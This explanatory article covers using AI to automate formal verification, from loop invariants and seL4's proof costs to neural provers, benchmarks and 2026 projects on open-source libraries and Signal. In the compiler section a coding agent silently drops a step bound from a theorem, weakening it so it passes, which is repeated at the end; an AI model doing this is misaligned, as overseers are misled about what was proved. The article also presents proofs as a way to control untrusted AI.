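# Using AI to automate formal verification: machine-checked proofs about software

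## What a machine-checked proof of a program is, and why its automation was proposed

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification on every input the specification covers. The specification states precisely, in a formal language, what the program must do. The proof is also written in a formal language, and a small program checks each step, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote the proof. Researchers have verified operating-system kernels and a file system this way, but the proofs took teams of experts years. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that AI should take over this work, and they put its full automation first on their list of challenge problems.

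### A small proof: the largest element of an array

Suppose a program finds the largest number in an array `a` of `n` whole numbers. The elements are numbered from zero, so they run from `a[0]` to `a[n-1]`.

```
max := a[0]
i := 1
while i < n:
    if a[i] > max:
        max := a[i]
    i := i + 1
return max
```

*Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025), a paper on training a language model to write verified code, uses this example in Verus, a verification tool for the programming language Rust. The specification has two parts. The precondition is what the program may assume about its input, here that the array is not empty (otherwise `a[0]` would not exist). The postcondition is what must be true of its output, here that every element is at most `max` and some element equals `max`. Without that last condition, a program that always returned the largest number the machine can store would pass.

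The loop is the hard part of the proof because its number of passes depends on the input, so the proof cannot cover them one at a time. The proof instead needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. For this loop, the invariant is that each of the first `i` elements is at most `max`, and one of them equals `max`. This is the postcondition with "the first `i` elements" in place of "all elements". Furia, Meyer and Velder (2012), in *Loop invariants*, worked through 21 algorithms and found standard patterns for weakening a postcondition into an invariant.

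The proof then takes three steps.

1. Before the first pass, `i` is 1 and `max` is `a[0]`. The first `i` elements are `a[0]` alone, which is at most itself and equal to itself, so the invariant holds.
2. Suppose the invariant holds at the start of a pass. If `a[i]` is greater than `max`, it is greater than everything before it as well, and `max` takes its value. If it is not, `max` stays as it was and is still at least as large as `a[i]`. Either way the invariant holds for one more element, and `i` goes up by one.
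3. The loop stops when `i` reaches `n`. The first `n` elements are the whole array, so the invariant has become the postcondition.

A formal version also needs the fact that `i` never exceeds `n`, because the failed test `i < n` shows only that `i` is at least `n`. *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods* (2024) includes this fact as a separate invariant in the corresponding program for finding the smallest element. The three steps also don't show that the loop ever stops. As Furia and colleagues explain, that requires a separate argument based on a quantity that shrinks with each pass and cannot shrink forever. In this loop, `n - i` is such a quantity.

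The proof covers arrays of every length, which testing cannot do. An array of ten 32-bit integers has 2³²⁰ possible values, or about 10⁹⁶, and a test tries one of them. Suppose a programmer had begun with `max := 0` and `i := 0`. The program would pass every test on positive numbers but return 0 instead of −2 for an array holding −4 and −2. An attempted proof would fail at step 1 because the invariant requires one of the first `i` elements to equal `max`, and when `i` is 0 there are no such elements.

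*Propose, Solve, Verify* distinguishes testing from formal verification by soundness. A test suite is unsound because it accepts some wrong programs. For example, if a prime-number checker is tested only on the input 3, a program that just checks whether the input equals 3 will pass. Formal verification is sound relative to the specification, meaning that any program it accepts meets the specification as long as the trusted base (everything this guarantee depends on, such as the proof checker and the compiler) is correct. It does not establish that the specification captures what people wanted.

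### Two kinds of tool

A proof assistant is software that checks proofs people write in it. The main ones are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. The user states a theorem, and the screen shows a proof state, which lists the goals still to prove and the assumptions available for proving them. The user then enters a tactic, a command that carries out one or more proof steps and leaves new, preferably simpler, goals. *PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof as a chain of such states that ends when no goals remain. For the array program, an induction tactic would produce two goals, matching steps 1 and 2 above. Another tactic would split the second goal into cases by whether `a[i]` is greater than `max`, and arithmetic tactics could prove the remaining goals.

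A tactic can be large, complex and even faulty without doing harm, because a much smaller component, the kernel, accepts or rejects the finished proof. In *Why Lean?*, Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), adds that Lean has several independent kernels and that users can export a proof and check it separately.

The main obstacle to using a proof assistant is the labour. Proofs about real systems depend on long chains of lemmas, which are auxiliary statements that someone has to think of, state and prove first. Ahn and colleagues count more than 100,000 lemmas and theorems in one operating-system project. In another, CertiKOS, they count nearly 200,000 lines of proof for fewer than 7,000 lines of verified code.

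A solver-backed verifier such as Dafny or Verus requires less work from the user, who writes the precondition, postcondition and loop invariants into the code as annotations. The tool translates the program and annotations into logical formulas that, if all true, guarantee that the program meets its specification. It then passes the formulas to an automatic solver such as Microsoft's Z3. For the array program, the formulas are essentially the three steps above, and the solver proves them without further help.

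These tools fail in a different way, by rejecting a correct program when a loop invariant is missing or too weak. *Dafny* (2014), an introduction to the tool, describes the loop body as a black box. After the loop, the verifier can use only the invariant and the fact that the loop condition is now false. *DafnyBench* (2024) shows two versions of a binary search, the standard method for finding a number in a sorted array, with the same executable code. Only the version with two invariants verifies. They state that the search limits stay within the array and that the number sought is in neither of the discarded parts.

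Even with good invariants, the solver can fail to prove something obvious to a reader. *DafnyPro* (2026) describes programs that build up a sequence in a loop and then return it as an array. Dafny may fail to prove that the sequence and the array hold identical elements until someone adds an assertion that they match. Better engineering can make such cases rarer but cannot eliminate them. Henry Rice's 1953 theorem implies that no general-purpose program analysis can accept all correct programs and reject all incorrect ones. A sound verifier therefore rejects some correct programs, so after a rejection the user has to work out whether the code is wrong or a hint is missing.

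### What proofs cost when people wrote them

The seL4 project kept unusually good records of its work. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that runs with full access to the hardware (unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant). Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (*seL4*, 2009) used Isabelle to prove that its C code always behaves as an abstract specification requires. The code was 8,700 lines long and the proof, including its libraries, was 200,000 lines long, or about 23 lines of proof for each line of code. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, says a printout of the proof would be about 3,500 pages long.

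Designing and writing the seL4 microkernel took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20. Of that, 9 person-years went into one-time work on tools, libraries and other groundwork, and 11 went into the proof of seL4 itself. The team expected the proof for a second project of the same kind to take about 6 person-years, still well over twice the effort of designing and writing the code.

Most of the labour went into invariants. The team worked in two stages, first from the abstract specification to a more detailed executable one, then from that to the C code. The first stage took 8 person-years, 80% of it spent establishing invariants. These resemble the array's invariant, but they concern the state of the whole system, and every operation has to preserve them. One requires that every reference the system might use points to an object of the expected type. Klein and colleagues proved more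 than 150 invariants, many of which depended on one another.

Because of that interdependence, changes also took a lot of proof work, and the amount was hard to predict. A new system call that bundled a few existing ones took a day to design and implement and less than a week to verify. Another change affected under 5% of the code but broke assumptions in many places, and re-verifying it took about a person-year, 17% of the original proof effort.

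Verifying seL4's C code uncovered 144 bugs, in addition to the 16 that student projects and an effort to adapt the kernel to another processor had found before that verification began in earnest. These counts are not a fair comparison of proof and testing, because nobody had mounted a full testing campaign. Many of the 144 were simple slips such as typing errors, and many were serious enough to crash the system or open a security hole. The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler and hardware were correct. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, later extended the proof to the binary code that the processor runs.

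### The 2023 proposal

Tegmark and Omohundro cite seL4 to show that such work is possible, with "gargantuan effort", and argue that AI has to do it quickly and at scale. Their aim is to control AI systems more capable than people. However intelligent a system is, it cannot prove a false theorem, so people could use its work without trusting it. The proposal also covers hardware, laboratories and governance. Its software part centres on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. A program comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy a given specification, and the recipient checks the proof before running the program.

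They divide the making of such code into four steps:

1. discover the algorithm and the knowledge it needs;
2. write the specification;
3. write code that meets the specification;
4. prove that it does.

People traditionally did all four steps. By 2023, machine learning was already better than people at the first step for many tasks, such as translation, but nobody could read the neural networks that held what it had learned. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep doing the second step, with AI helping to make sure that no desirable property has been left out. They call the third and fourth steps the really hard ones and want AI to take them over. In *Provably Safe AI*, a December talk, Tegmark (2023) illustrated the sequence with a toy case: training a neural network to add binary numbers, automatically extracting its method as Python code, and then proving in Dafny that the method adds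 all numbers correctly, including those the network never saw in training.

The argument for letting an untrusted machine write proofs is that a proof is much easier to check than to find. A formal proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with their length, so finding a valid one can be extremely hard. But the checker for Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, is only 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro's plan therefore allows AI to write the code and the proof, but never the checker.

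A proof that is easy to check can still take a long search to find. The two authors proposed shortening the search by breaking proofs into lemmas. If a proof of length 2n splits into two lemmas of length n, the search has to cover about 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ candidates instead of 2²ⁿ. With n at 20, that is two million instead of a trillion. This requires knowing where to split the proof, which is much of the difficulty for programs, as the years spent on seL4's invariants suggest. They also noted that automatic provers had gone from proving 56.5% of Metamath's theorems in 2020 to 82.6% in 2022. Those were mathematical theorems that people had already proved, and a 200,000-line proof about C code is a much harder task. The two authors conceded that no existing AI could verify software as their plan required.

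They also argue from Gödel's completeness theorem that people should insist on proofs. By that theorem, any statement that is true in every situation a set of axioms allows can be proved from those axioms. So if a safety property has no proof, some situation the axioms allow violates it, and a capable adversary may find that situation. This seems right, but the theorem doesn't limit how long the proof might be. A system could be safe but have a proof too long for anyone to find, which is another reason to care how good automatic proof search is.

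The paper closes with a list of challenge problems. Problem 9.1 is to fully automate formal verification, and theorem proving more generally, with language models and other AI tools. Problem 9.2 is to create benchmarks by building a large database of correct programs with their formal specifications and proofs. Lean's users had already built a comparable collection for mathematics, with more than 100,000 machine-checked theorems by 2023.

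Tegmark's group answered the second challenge with *DafnyBench* and then with a larger collection, described in *A benchmark for vericoding* (Lin, 2025). Vericoding means generating both code and a proof that the code meets a given formal specification. Tegmark's Beneficial AI Foundation has since joined the messaging service Signal and Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, in an attempt to verify Signal's protocol and its Rust code (Lean FRO, 2026). In Britain, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is putting £59m into a programme called Safeguarded AI, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's programme thesis as revised in May 2026, moves £18m from fine-tuning models to tools that let fleets of AI agents produce verified software, with cybersecurity as the first application.

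## How AI systems find proofs

AI systems find proofs by guessing and checking. A language model receives the current goal as text and proposes a tactic. The proof assistant runs the tactic and returns either an error or the goals that remain, and the model tries again from there. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example in Lean, the theorem that if n ≤ m, then n + k ≤ m + k. The tactic `induction k` replaces it with two goals. The first is n + 0 ≤ m + 0, which is the same as the assumption n ≤ m, so a single tactic closes it. The second is to prove n + k + 1 ≤ m + k + 1 from n + k ≤ m + k. A library theorem removes the 1 from both sides, and one more tactic closes the goal because n + k ≤ m + k is already assumed.

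When a system guesses the wrong tactic, Lean may reject it immediately, for instance because it names a lemma that doesn't exist. The tactic may also run without error but leave a false goal, which no later tactic can prove. Systems that work one tactic at a time therefore keep many partial proofs open and need a way to choose which to extend. Other systems write a whole proof and revise it when the checker returns errors.

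The checker also supplies a training signal. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. This depends on the rewards being right. If another model grades proofs written in English, it will accept some bad ones, and training will make those more likely too. A kernel accepts only valid proofs unless it has a bug. It also takes little compute to run, and every proof it accepts can become a new training example. *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) compares theorem proving to the board game Go because in both, a program can determine whether an attempt succeeded and can generate new data to learn from.

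Finding proofs is harder than playing Go in some respects, as Lample and colleagues point out. The number of possible tactics is unlimited. A wrong tactic frequently leaves an unprovable goal, and the search then wastes time on it, whereas a weak move in Go often leaves the game winnable. The reward is also sparse. If all attempts at a theorem fail, they all score zero, so the scores don't show which attempt came closest.

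### From GPT-f to AlphaProof

Polu and Sutskever's system, GPT-f, worked in Metamath, where each step applies an earlier theorem and fills in its variables. For example, one can prove 3 + 2 = 5 using the rule that two things equal to a third are equal to each other. The prover must then supply the third term, here 4 + 1, which does not appear in the goal. Mechanical methods are bad at generating such terms, but a language model can write them directly.

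For each goal, GPT-f sampled 32 candidate steps. It put the resulting goals in a queue, ordered by the probability the model assigned to the steps leading to them. Polu and Sutskever then trained the model to predict whether a search would prove a given goal, and ordered the queue by that prediction instead. After two rounds of this, their 700-million-parameter model proved 47.2% of the validation theorems, up from 42.6%. Retraining on newly found proofs without the prediction gave only 43.2%.

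HyperTree Proof Search, from Meta, changed how the search scores a tactic that splits a goal into subgoals. Every subgoal must be proved, so Lample and colleagues multiplied the estimated chances of proving each one. A tactic that leaves two subgoals with chances of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.09, well below a tactic that leaves one subgoal with a chance of 0.5. The team also trained the model during the search and sent updated versions to the provers every five minutes.

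The 56.5% and 82.6% that Tegmark and Omohundro quoted are these two systems' Metamath scores, but neither was measured on held-out test theorems. GPT-f scored 56.5% on about 1,000 validation theorems and almost the same, 56.2%, on test theorems. The 82.6% is more misleading, because it counts the validation theorems that Meta's system proved at least once during training, while it was practising on those statements (though without seeing the human proofs). The system proved 72.4% of the test theorems, which were new to it. The improvement between 2020 and 2022 was therefore about 16 percentage points, not 26. The higher figure still has some relevance to software, because a verification project has a fixed list of lemmas to prove and a system can practise on them.

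People had formalised relatively few problems for AI systems to practise on, so Google DeepMind translated problems automatically to train AlphaProof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how a version of the language model Gemini turned about 1 million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements. A mistranslation did little harm, since the result was still a definite statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove. The main training took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips (TPUs) for 20 days.

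AlphaProof could also train further on the problem it was trying to solve. When ordinary search failed, a generator wrote many variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof trained on those while it kept trying the original. On past International Mathematical Olympiad problems, excluding geometry, AlphaProof proved 33.2% with two chip-minutes of search per problem and 43.7% with 12 chip-hours. With 500 chip-days of extra training per problem, it proved 58.3%.

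At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems after experts translated them into Lean by hand. Each solution took two to three days. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and their combined score of 28 out of 42 was in the silver-medal range.

### Splitting a proof into lemmas

AlphaProof built its proofs one tactic at a time, whereas *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) starts with a plan. A large general model, DeepSeek-V3, reasons about the theorem in ordinary language and then writes a Lean outline, which lists intermediate statements with the placeholder `sorry` where each proof should go. A much smaller model then tries to fill in the proofs and may use earlier statements as assumptions for later ones. This approach suits language models because, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement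 Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), they are often better at planning a proof than at writing out every formal step.

In Tegmark and Omohundro's calculation, a proof has 40 symbols, each with two possible values, so a search covers 2⁴⁰ candidates. A lemma halfway through splits this into two 20-symbol searches that together cover about 2.1 million candidates, a reduction by a factor of 524,288. An uneven split saves less, because searches for parts of 10 and 30 symbols together cover about 1.07 billion.

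The calculation assumes that the right lemma is already known. If the search also has to find the lemma, each wrong guess can add another 2.1 million candidates, and after 524,288 guesses splitting the proof no longer reduces the search. There are exactly 524,288 strings of 19 symbols, so a blind search for a lemma shorter than either half of the proof could cancel the whole reduction. Splitting helps only when something narrows the choice of lemma, as the general model's plan does in DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

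Splitting a hard theorem also helps with the sparse reward, because its subgoals are easier theorems to practise on. Ren and colleagues added these subgoals to the training problems. In the final stage of training, a proof scored 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 otherwise. Early in that stage, proofs were also penalized if they dropped lemmas from the plan. With 8,192 attempts at each problem, the finished model proved 88.9% of the test problems in miniF2F, a set of mostly school-level competition problems. It solved 49 of 658 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

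All these scores are now out of date. By April 2026, two newer agents, AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent, had each solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026).

### What software adds

To find a proof, an AI system may have to generate a term that doesn't appear in the statement being proved. GPT-f, for example, had to generate the expression 4 + 1. Proofs about software make this harder because they need whole invariants, which the specification usually doesn't contain.

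Tegmark and Omohundro were optimistic about finding the right lemmas for programs. They argued that good programmers always have a reason for thinking their code correct and already divide it into parts that can be reasoned about separately, so AI could formalise that reasoning. But Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Goedel-Code-Prover* that, although textbooks and online discussions are full of mathematical proofs in ordinary language, almost nobody writes down how to prove that a program meets its specification. Language models therefore have little to learn from, and the lemmas they propose for programs are often imprecise or no simpler than the original goal.

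Each project also has its own vocabulary. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) asked two general-purpose models from late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, to prove a theorem from the seL4 microkernel. The theorem states that if the system has no dangling pointers (references to objects that no longer exist), swapping two capabilities (seL4's tokens of access) does not create any. The human proof has three steps. Both models chose some relevant tactics, but they misused `wp`, a tactic central to seL4's proofs, and cited lemmas that don't exist. Several rounds of feedback from Isabelle did not fix the proofs.

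Unlike a mathematical theorem, software also changes after it has been verified, and even a small change to seL4 could require a lot of new proof work. The experiments below all use fixed versions of the code, so they measure how well AI can write proofs but not how well it can maintain them.

### Lemmas from seL4 and small programs in Lean

He and colleagues built a system that searches one step at a time, much as GPT-f did. They replayed existing seL4 proofs in Isabelle and recorded 181,887 pairs, each consisting of a proof state and the step a person took next. They trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on these pairs. For each state, the model proposes 128 steps. When Isabelle rejects one, the system tries to repair it, for example by replacing a nonexistent lemma with one that has a similar name. Two tools look for counterexamples so the search can drop false goals. If the search fails,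 Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that passes goals to automatic solvers, tries to finish the proof from the 16 most promising states.

The system proved 77.6% of roughly 2,800 seL4 theorems that were not in its training data, while Sledgehammer alone proved 40.3%. It proved 69.8% of a harder group, taken from three parts of the project that were not used in training. The paper reports 89.0% for the ordinary test set, but its counts of 811 proofs and 199 failures give about 80%. Training on seL4's proofs was essential, since the same model and search proved none of the theorems without that training and without Sledgehammer.

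These rates overstate how much labour the system could replace, because many seL4 lemmas have short proofs. Where the human proof was longer than 10 lines, the success rate fell to about 20%. The theorems the system proved account for 36.2% of the lines of proof in the evaluation. That figure is a better guide than He and colleagues' estimate that the system would save 71.1% of expert effort. Their estimate comes from a simulation in which a person writes the first part of each proof, and it is an average that gives a one-line proof the same weight as a long one.

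The system also did not have to find the lemmas. The seL4 team had already invented the invariants and stated every theorem, and establishing invariants had been most of the team's work. He and colleagues therefore tested the proof search after the seL4 team had chosen where to split the proof.

Goedel-Code-Prover does choose its own lemmas, though for much smaller programs. Its 8-billion-parameter model proposes lemmas together with a proof that the goal follows from them, and Lean checks that proof. Anything follows from a false lemma, so the system also tests each lemma on random inputs and rejects the whole proposal if it finds a counterexample.

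Proposals that survive get a score for how much simpler the lemmas are than the goal. Li and colleagues measure the difficulty d of a statement by counting its logical and program operators. They combine the difficulties of the lemmas into a single number D and compare it with the difficulty of the goal G:

- D = T × ln(exp(d₁/T) + exp(d₂/T) + …), where T is a smoothing constant
- score = 1 − D/d(G), or 0 if that is negative

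D stays close to the difficulty of the hardest lemma, so a proposal with one hard lemma scores badly however easy the others are. In one example from the paper, a function returns the only element that appears once in a list. The goal has 18 operators, and the two lemmas have 7 and 8. With T set to 1, D is 8.3 and the score is 0.54.

The score is also the reward in training, so the model gets partial credit for a good plan before any lemma is proved. The score is only a proxy, however, because a short statement can need a very long proof.

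Goedel-Code-Prover proved 62.0% of 427 Lean tasks from three benchmarks. It proved 68.8% of the introductory exercises in Verina, 54.0% of the problems in Clever and 62.3% of the classical algorithms in AlgoVeri. The best of the other systems tested proved about 24%, but Li and colleagues did not give the systems equal computing time. The proofs averaged between 8 and 17 lemmas, depending on the benchmark, and the longest was 680 lines long.

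### A compiler proof with a general coding agent

A general coding agent can also write proofs without special training for the project. It edits files, runs the checker, reads the errors and continues, sometimes for hours. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes using Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, to prove part of a compiler correct in Rocq. The compiler, CertiCoq, translates programs written in Rocq's own language into C or WebAssembly. One of its stages rewrites a program so that every intermediate result has a name, and the agent's task was to prove that the rewritten program computes the same result as the original.

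The main human contribution was an existing proof that the agent could use as a template. Experts had spent several months proving a closely related stage correct, in 5,294 lines of Rocq. Paraskevopoulou first asked the agent to finish an abandoned partial proof of about 1,200 lines, but it kept repeating the same failed attempts. It made progress after starting over with instructions to follow the template.

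The agent then wrote the theorem statements, laid out the 13 cases of the main theorem and filled them in, stating extra lemmas as it needed them. Paraskevopoulou chose the order of work, reviewed the results and supplied a few key mathematical ideas in ordinary language. The work took 114 prompts, many as brief as "Carry on please." The only proof text written by hand was a correction to two tactics. The agent ran the checker or build tool 872 times, partly because it could not view Rocq's proof state and had to recompile after each fix.

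The finished proof has 7,783 lines and took about 96 hours. The template took experts months, but the two times are not directly comparable because the experts also had to invent the proof technique. The new proof is 47% longer than the template, partly because the agent's proofs were wordier.

The result covers only programs that terminate. The template also handled programs that run forever, by showing that the translated program takes at least as many steps as the original. The agent found that this isn't always true for the new stage, where a function call can take three steps before translation and two after. Before explaining this obstacle, it had removed the bound on steps from the theorem without saying so, which made the theorem weaker and easier to prove. Rocq accepted the weaker version, and the change was noticed only during work on the final theorems.

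Paraskevopoulou supervised the agent intermittently while doing other work and didn't log the hours, so the experiment doesn't show how much expert time the agent saved.

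## How much software AI has verified

By November 2026, AI systems had proved properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries and from the messaging service Signal. A year earlier, researchers were testing such systems mainly on single functions. The older tests are easier to interpret because every model attempts the same tasks, whereas each large project's team chose its own target.

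### Single functions

The vericoding benchmark that Lin and others released in September 2025 has 12,504 formal specifications, each of which needs both a program and a proof. Of these, 7,141 are in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus. Some come from existing verification benchmarks. The team derived others from ordinary programming exercises or from documentation for mathematical libraries such as NumPy. Language models translated many specifications from one language to another. After quality checks, 10,868 tasks remained for the experiments.

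One task is to add two binary numbers, each stored as a list of digits with the lowest digit first. The specification requires the result to contain only zeros and ones, and its value to equal the sum of the inputs' values. The usual program works through the digits and carries a 1 when necessary. Its loop invariant is that, after `i` digits, the value of the result plus the carry times 2ⁱ equals the sum of the numbers formed by the first `i` digits of each input. The specification doesn't mention a carry, so the model has to work out that part of the invariant itself.

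Each model had five attempts at most of the tasks and saw the checker's error messages after each failure. The success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean.

Much of the gap between Dafny and Lean comes from how much of the proof the model has to write. In Dafny, a model that finds the right invariant can often leave the remaining arithmetic to the solver, but in Lean it has to prove each case with tactics. Verus also has a solver, but it checks Rust code, which uses integers of limited size, so the proof must also show that no calculation overflows. Dafny's ordinary integers don't require this because they have no upper limit.

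The tasks also differ between the languages, so the three rates are not a clean comparison of them. About 63% of the Lean tasks in the experiments come from FVAPPS, a collection that the benchmark includes only in Lean. Some FVAPPS tasks require several functions that work together. One requires functions that insert and remove elements of a heap (a structure for retrieving elements in order), with a proof that removing all the elements produces a sorted list.

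DafnyBench is an easier benchmark because its 782 programs come with their code and specifications, and the model only has to restore the missing hints, such as loop invariants. The best score was about 68% in 2024, and Lin reports 89% for the best single model a year later. The paper's more widely quoted figure, 96%, counts a program as verified if any of several models succeeded. Pooling is a reasonable way to use these models, since Dafny identifies the attempts that worked.

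### Whole repositories

Real programs consist of many functions that depend on one another. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could write and verify entire projects. Its 43 Lean projects contain 2,705 specifications in total. Thirteen are based on software that people had already written in a verification language, and 30 on popular Python libraries. The projects include blockchain protocols, distributed systems and basic data structures.

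In a small example from the paper, a program manages bank accounts. The agent receives the type signatures of functions such as `createAccount` and `getBalance` and must write the functions. One specification requires that creating an account that does not yet exist gives it a balance of zero. The agent must prove that its code meets this and every other specification in the project.

With a 90-minute budget, the best agent met 87.3% of the specifications but finished only 27 of the 43 projects. A project counts as finished only if the agent proves all its specifications, because the code could still have a bug that violates an unproved one. If an agent had an independent 87.3% chance of proving each specification, it would finish a project of average size, with 63 specifications, about once in 5,000 attempts. The agent did far better than that, so its failures must have been concentrated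 in certain projects, including the hardest, where it proved nothing.

Ye and colleagues trace the failures largely to specifications that involve several modules. If the bank had to guarantee that the balances always add up to the money deposited, every function that changes an account would have to preserve this property, and proofs about one function would rely on the others preserving it. seL4's invariants depended on one another in the same way. A person would usually build a library of lemmas about the shared data first and then use it throughout the project, but the agents tended to work on each specification separately.

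Freedom to write the code helped agents on easier projects, where they replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one that met the same specifications. On harder projects, it caused trouble because a rewritten function could break proofs elsewhere. On ten projects, every agent failed, even when given working code that it only had to prove correct.

The 2025 figure of 27% for Lean now looks out of date, because the best agent finishes most of a set of multi-module Lean projects. But even the unfinished Vero projects are easier than existing software in one respect. People prepared them for verification, with clean interfaces and a specification for each requirement, and most software has neither.

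### Why the largest projects verify compiled code

The two largest AI verification projects of 2026 started from the compiled program, the sequence of instructions that a processor executes, rather than rewriting the software for a proof assistant.

Proofs about compiled code don't require trusting the compiler, because any bug it introduces is in the instructions being checked and will make the proof fail. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) gives two more reasons to verify compiled code. A complete model of the processor's instructions can be smaller than one of a programming language. The same model also works for programs from many languages and compilers, and for code written directly in machine instructions.

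Proofs about compiled code are much longer than proofs about source code, because compiling removes much of the structure that makes a program understandable. Variables become numbered registers and memory addresses, so a proof has to establish facts that are obvious in the source code, such as that writing to one array leaves another unchanged. Verifying compiled code would have been a poor choice when people wrote every line of a proof, but the extra length matters less when AI writes them.

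A proof about compiled code also covers only that version of the program. Compiling the same source for another processor produces different instructions, which need a new proof.

### 123 open-source libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with Theorem, a formal methods company. The two companies used Claude to verify code from 123 libraries in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes.

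Choosing OSS-Fuzz largely solved the problem of where to get specifications, because its libraries already had fuzz tests, small programs that pass an input to some part of the library. The team automatically converted these tests into formal specifications, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A fuzz test shows that the program did not crash on the inputs tried, while proving the corresponding theorem shows that it does not crash on any input up to 64 MB.

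The theorems cover 239 entry points, the places where fuzz tests call the libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the property as a normal exit, without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. An assertion is a condition the programmer wrote into the code and expected always to hold. This property is much weaker than correctness, since an image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would satisfy it. But it rules out an important class of security holes, because attackers often take over a program by making it read or write memory it should not touch.

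Published figures for the length of the proofs disagree. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) and OpenNET both give 180 million lines, which OpenNET describes as the total volume of proofs in Rocq. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) refers to "a billion lines of Rocq" and links to Anthropic's account of the same project.

The lower number, 180 million lines, fits the project's other figures better. It averages about 750,000 lines for each of the 239 entry points, close to the 600,000 that OpenNET gives for a binary with 18,000 instructions. A billion lines would average more than 4 million. If that number is right, it probably includes something besides the finished no-crash proofs, such as abandoned attempts, but it is unclear from Keles's sentence what was counted.

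Even the lower total is 900 times the length of seL4's 200,000-line proof, but comparing lengths overstates how much more the project accomplished. Proofs about machine instructions are long, AI-written proofs tend to be wordy, and seL4's proof established that the code does everything its specification requires. Claude wrote 600,000 lines of proof, about 33 per instruction, to show that an 18,000-instruction program doesn't crash.

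While attempting the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, where certain inputs made the program write past the end of a block of memory. If an entry point can trigger such a bug, its no-crash theorem is false and can't be proved until the bug is fixed. The proofs are about code compiled for RISC-V, but the fixes are useful on any processor.

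The choice of RISC-V limits what the proofs guarantee to ordinary users. Its instruction set is relatively simple, but Leip notes that x86, which is harder to model, is much more widely used. A library on a typical laptop therefore has different instructions from the ones Claude verified. Leip's team, a collaboration between the security company Zellic and V12, has published a proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux, which it produced using AI models with expert guidance.

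The team also did not model multiple threads running at once, hardware faults, or dynamic linking, in which a program loads shared libraries when it runs. The proofs do not cover these, or any parts of a library that no fuzz test reaches.

Two smaller experiments proved more than the absence of crashes. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression method, conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the format. It also wrote an interpreter in Rust for part of the Python language, and a Verus proof that the interpreter follows the rules of CPython, the standard implementation. The team then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both, and the results matched in 99.95% of cases. OpenNET describes the roughly 850 mismatches as known edge cases. The proof compares the interpreter with a formal description of Python, and these tests helped check whether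 that description was accurate.

### Signal's encryption

Google DeepMind's project covered far less code but proved much stronger properties. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to verify parts of libsignal, the library that implements Signal's encryption. They verified instructions for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm architecture that most phones use, whereas the Beneficial AI Foundation's project with Signal starts from the Rust source.

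Signal's protocol has two main parts. A handshake called PQXDH lets two people agree on a secret key, using methods intended to withstand quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. The Triple Ratchet then keeps changing the keys as they exchange messages. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved four properties:

- **Handshake secrecy:** an attacker cannot learn the key that the handshake produces.
- **Authentication:** an attacker cannot pass for one of the two people.
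- **Forward secrecy:** an attacker who steals the current keys cannot use them to read earlier messages.
- **Post-compromise security:** after such a theft, the conversation can become secret again once the keys have changed.

Security properties such as forward secrecy are harder to state and prove than the absence of crashes. Forward secrecy concerns a whole conversation and what an attacker could work out from it, whereas a crash happens in one run of one program. The proof also has to connect the protocol's mathematics to what the processor does with each register and memory address, because a sound protocol gives no protection if a coding error sends the wrong key.

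The method separates what people must trust from what they can leave to AI. An agent writes the specifications in Lean under human guidance, and people approve them. A second set of Lean definitions describes what each AArch64 instruction does. Prover agents then work on the proofs without supervision, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification. This prevents the problem in Paraskevopoulou's compiler experiment, where an agent quietly weakened a theorem to make it easier to prove.

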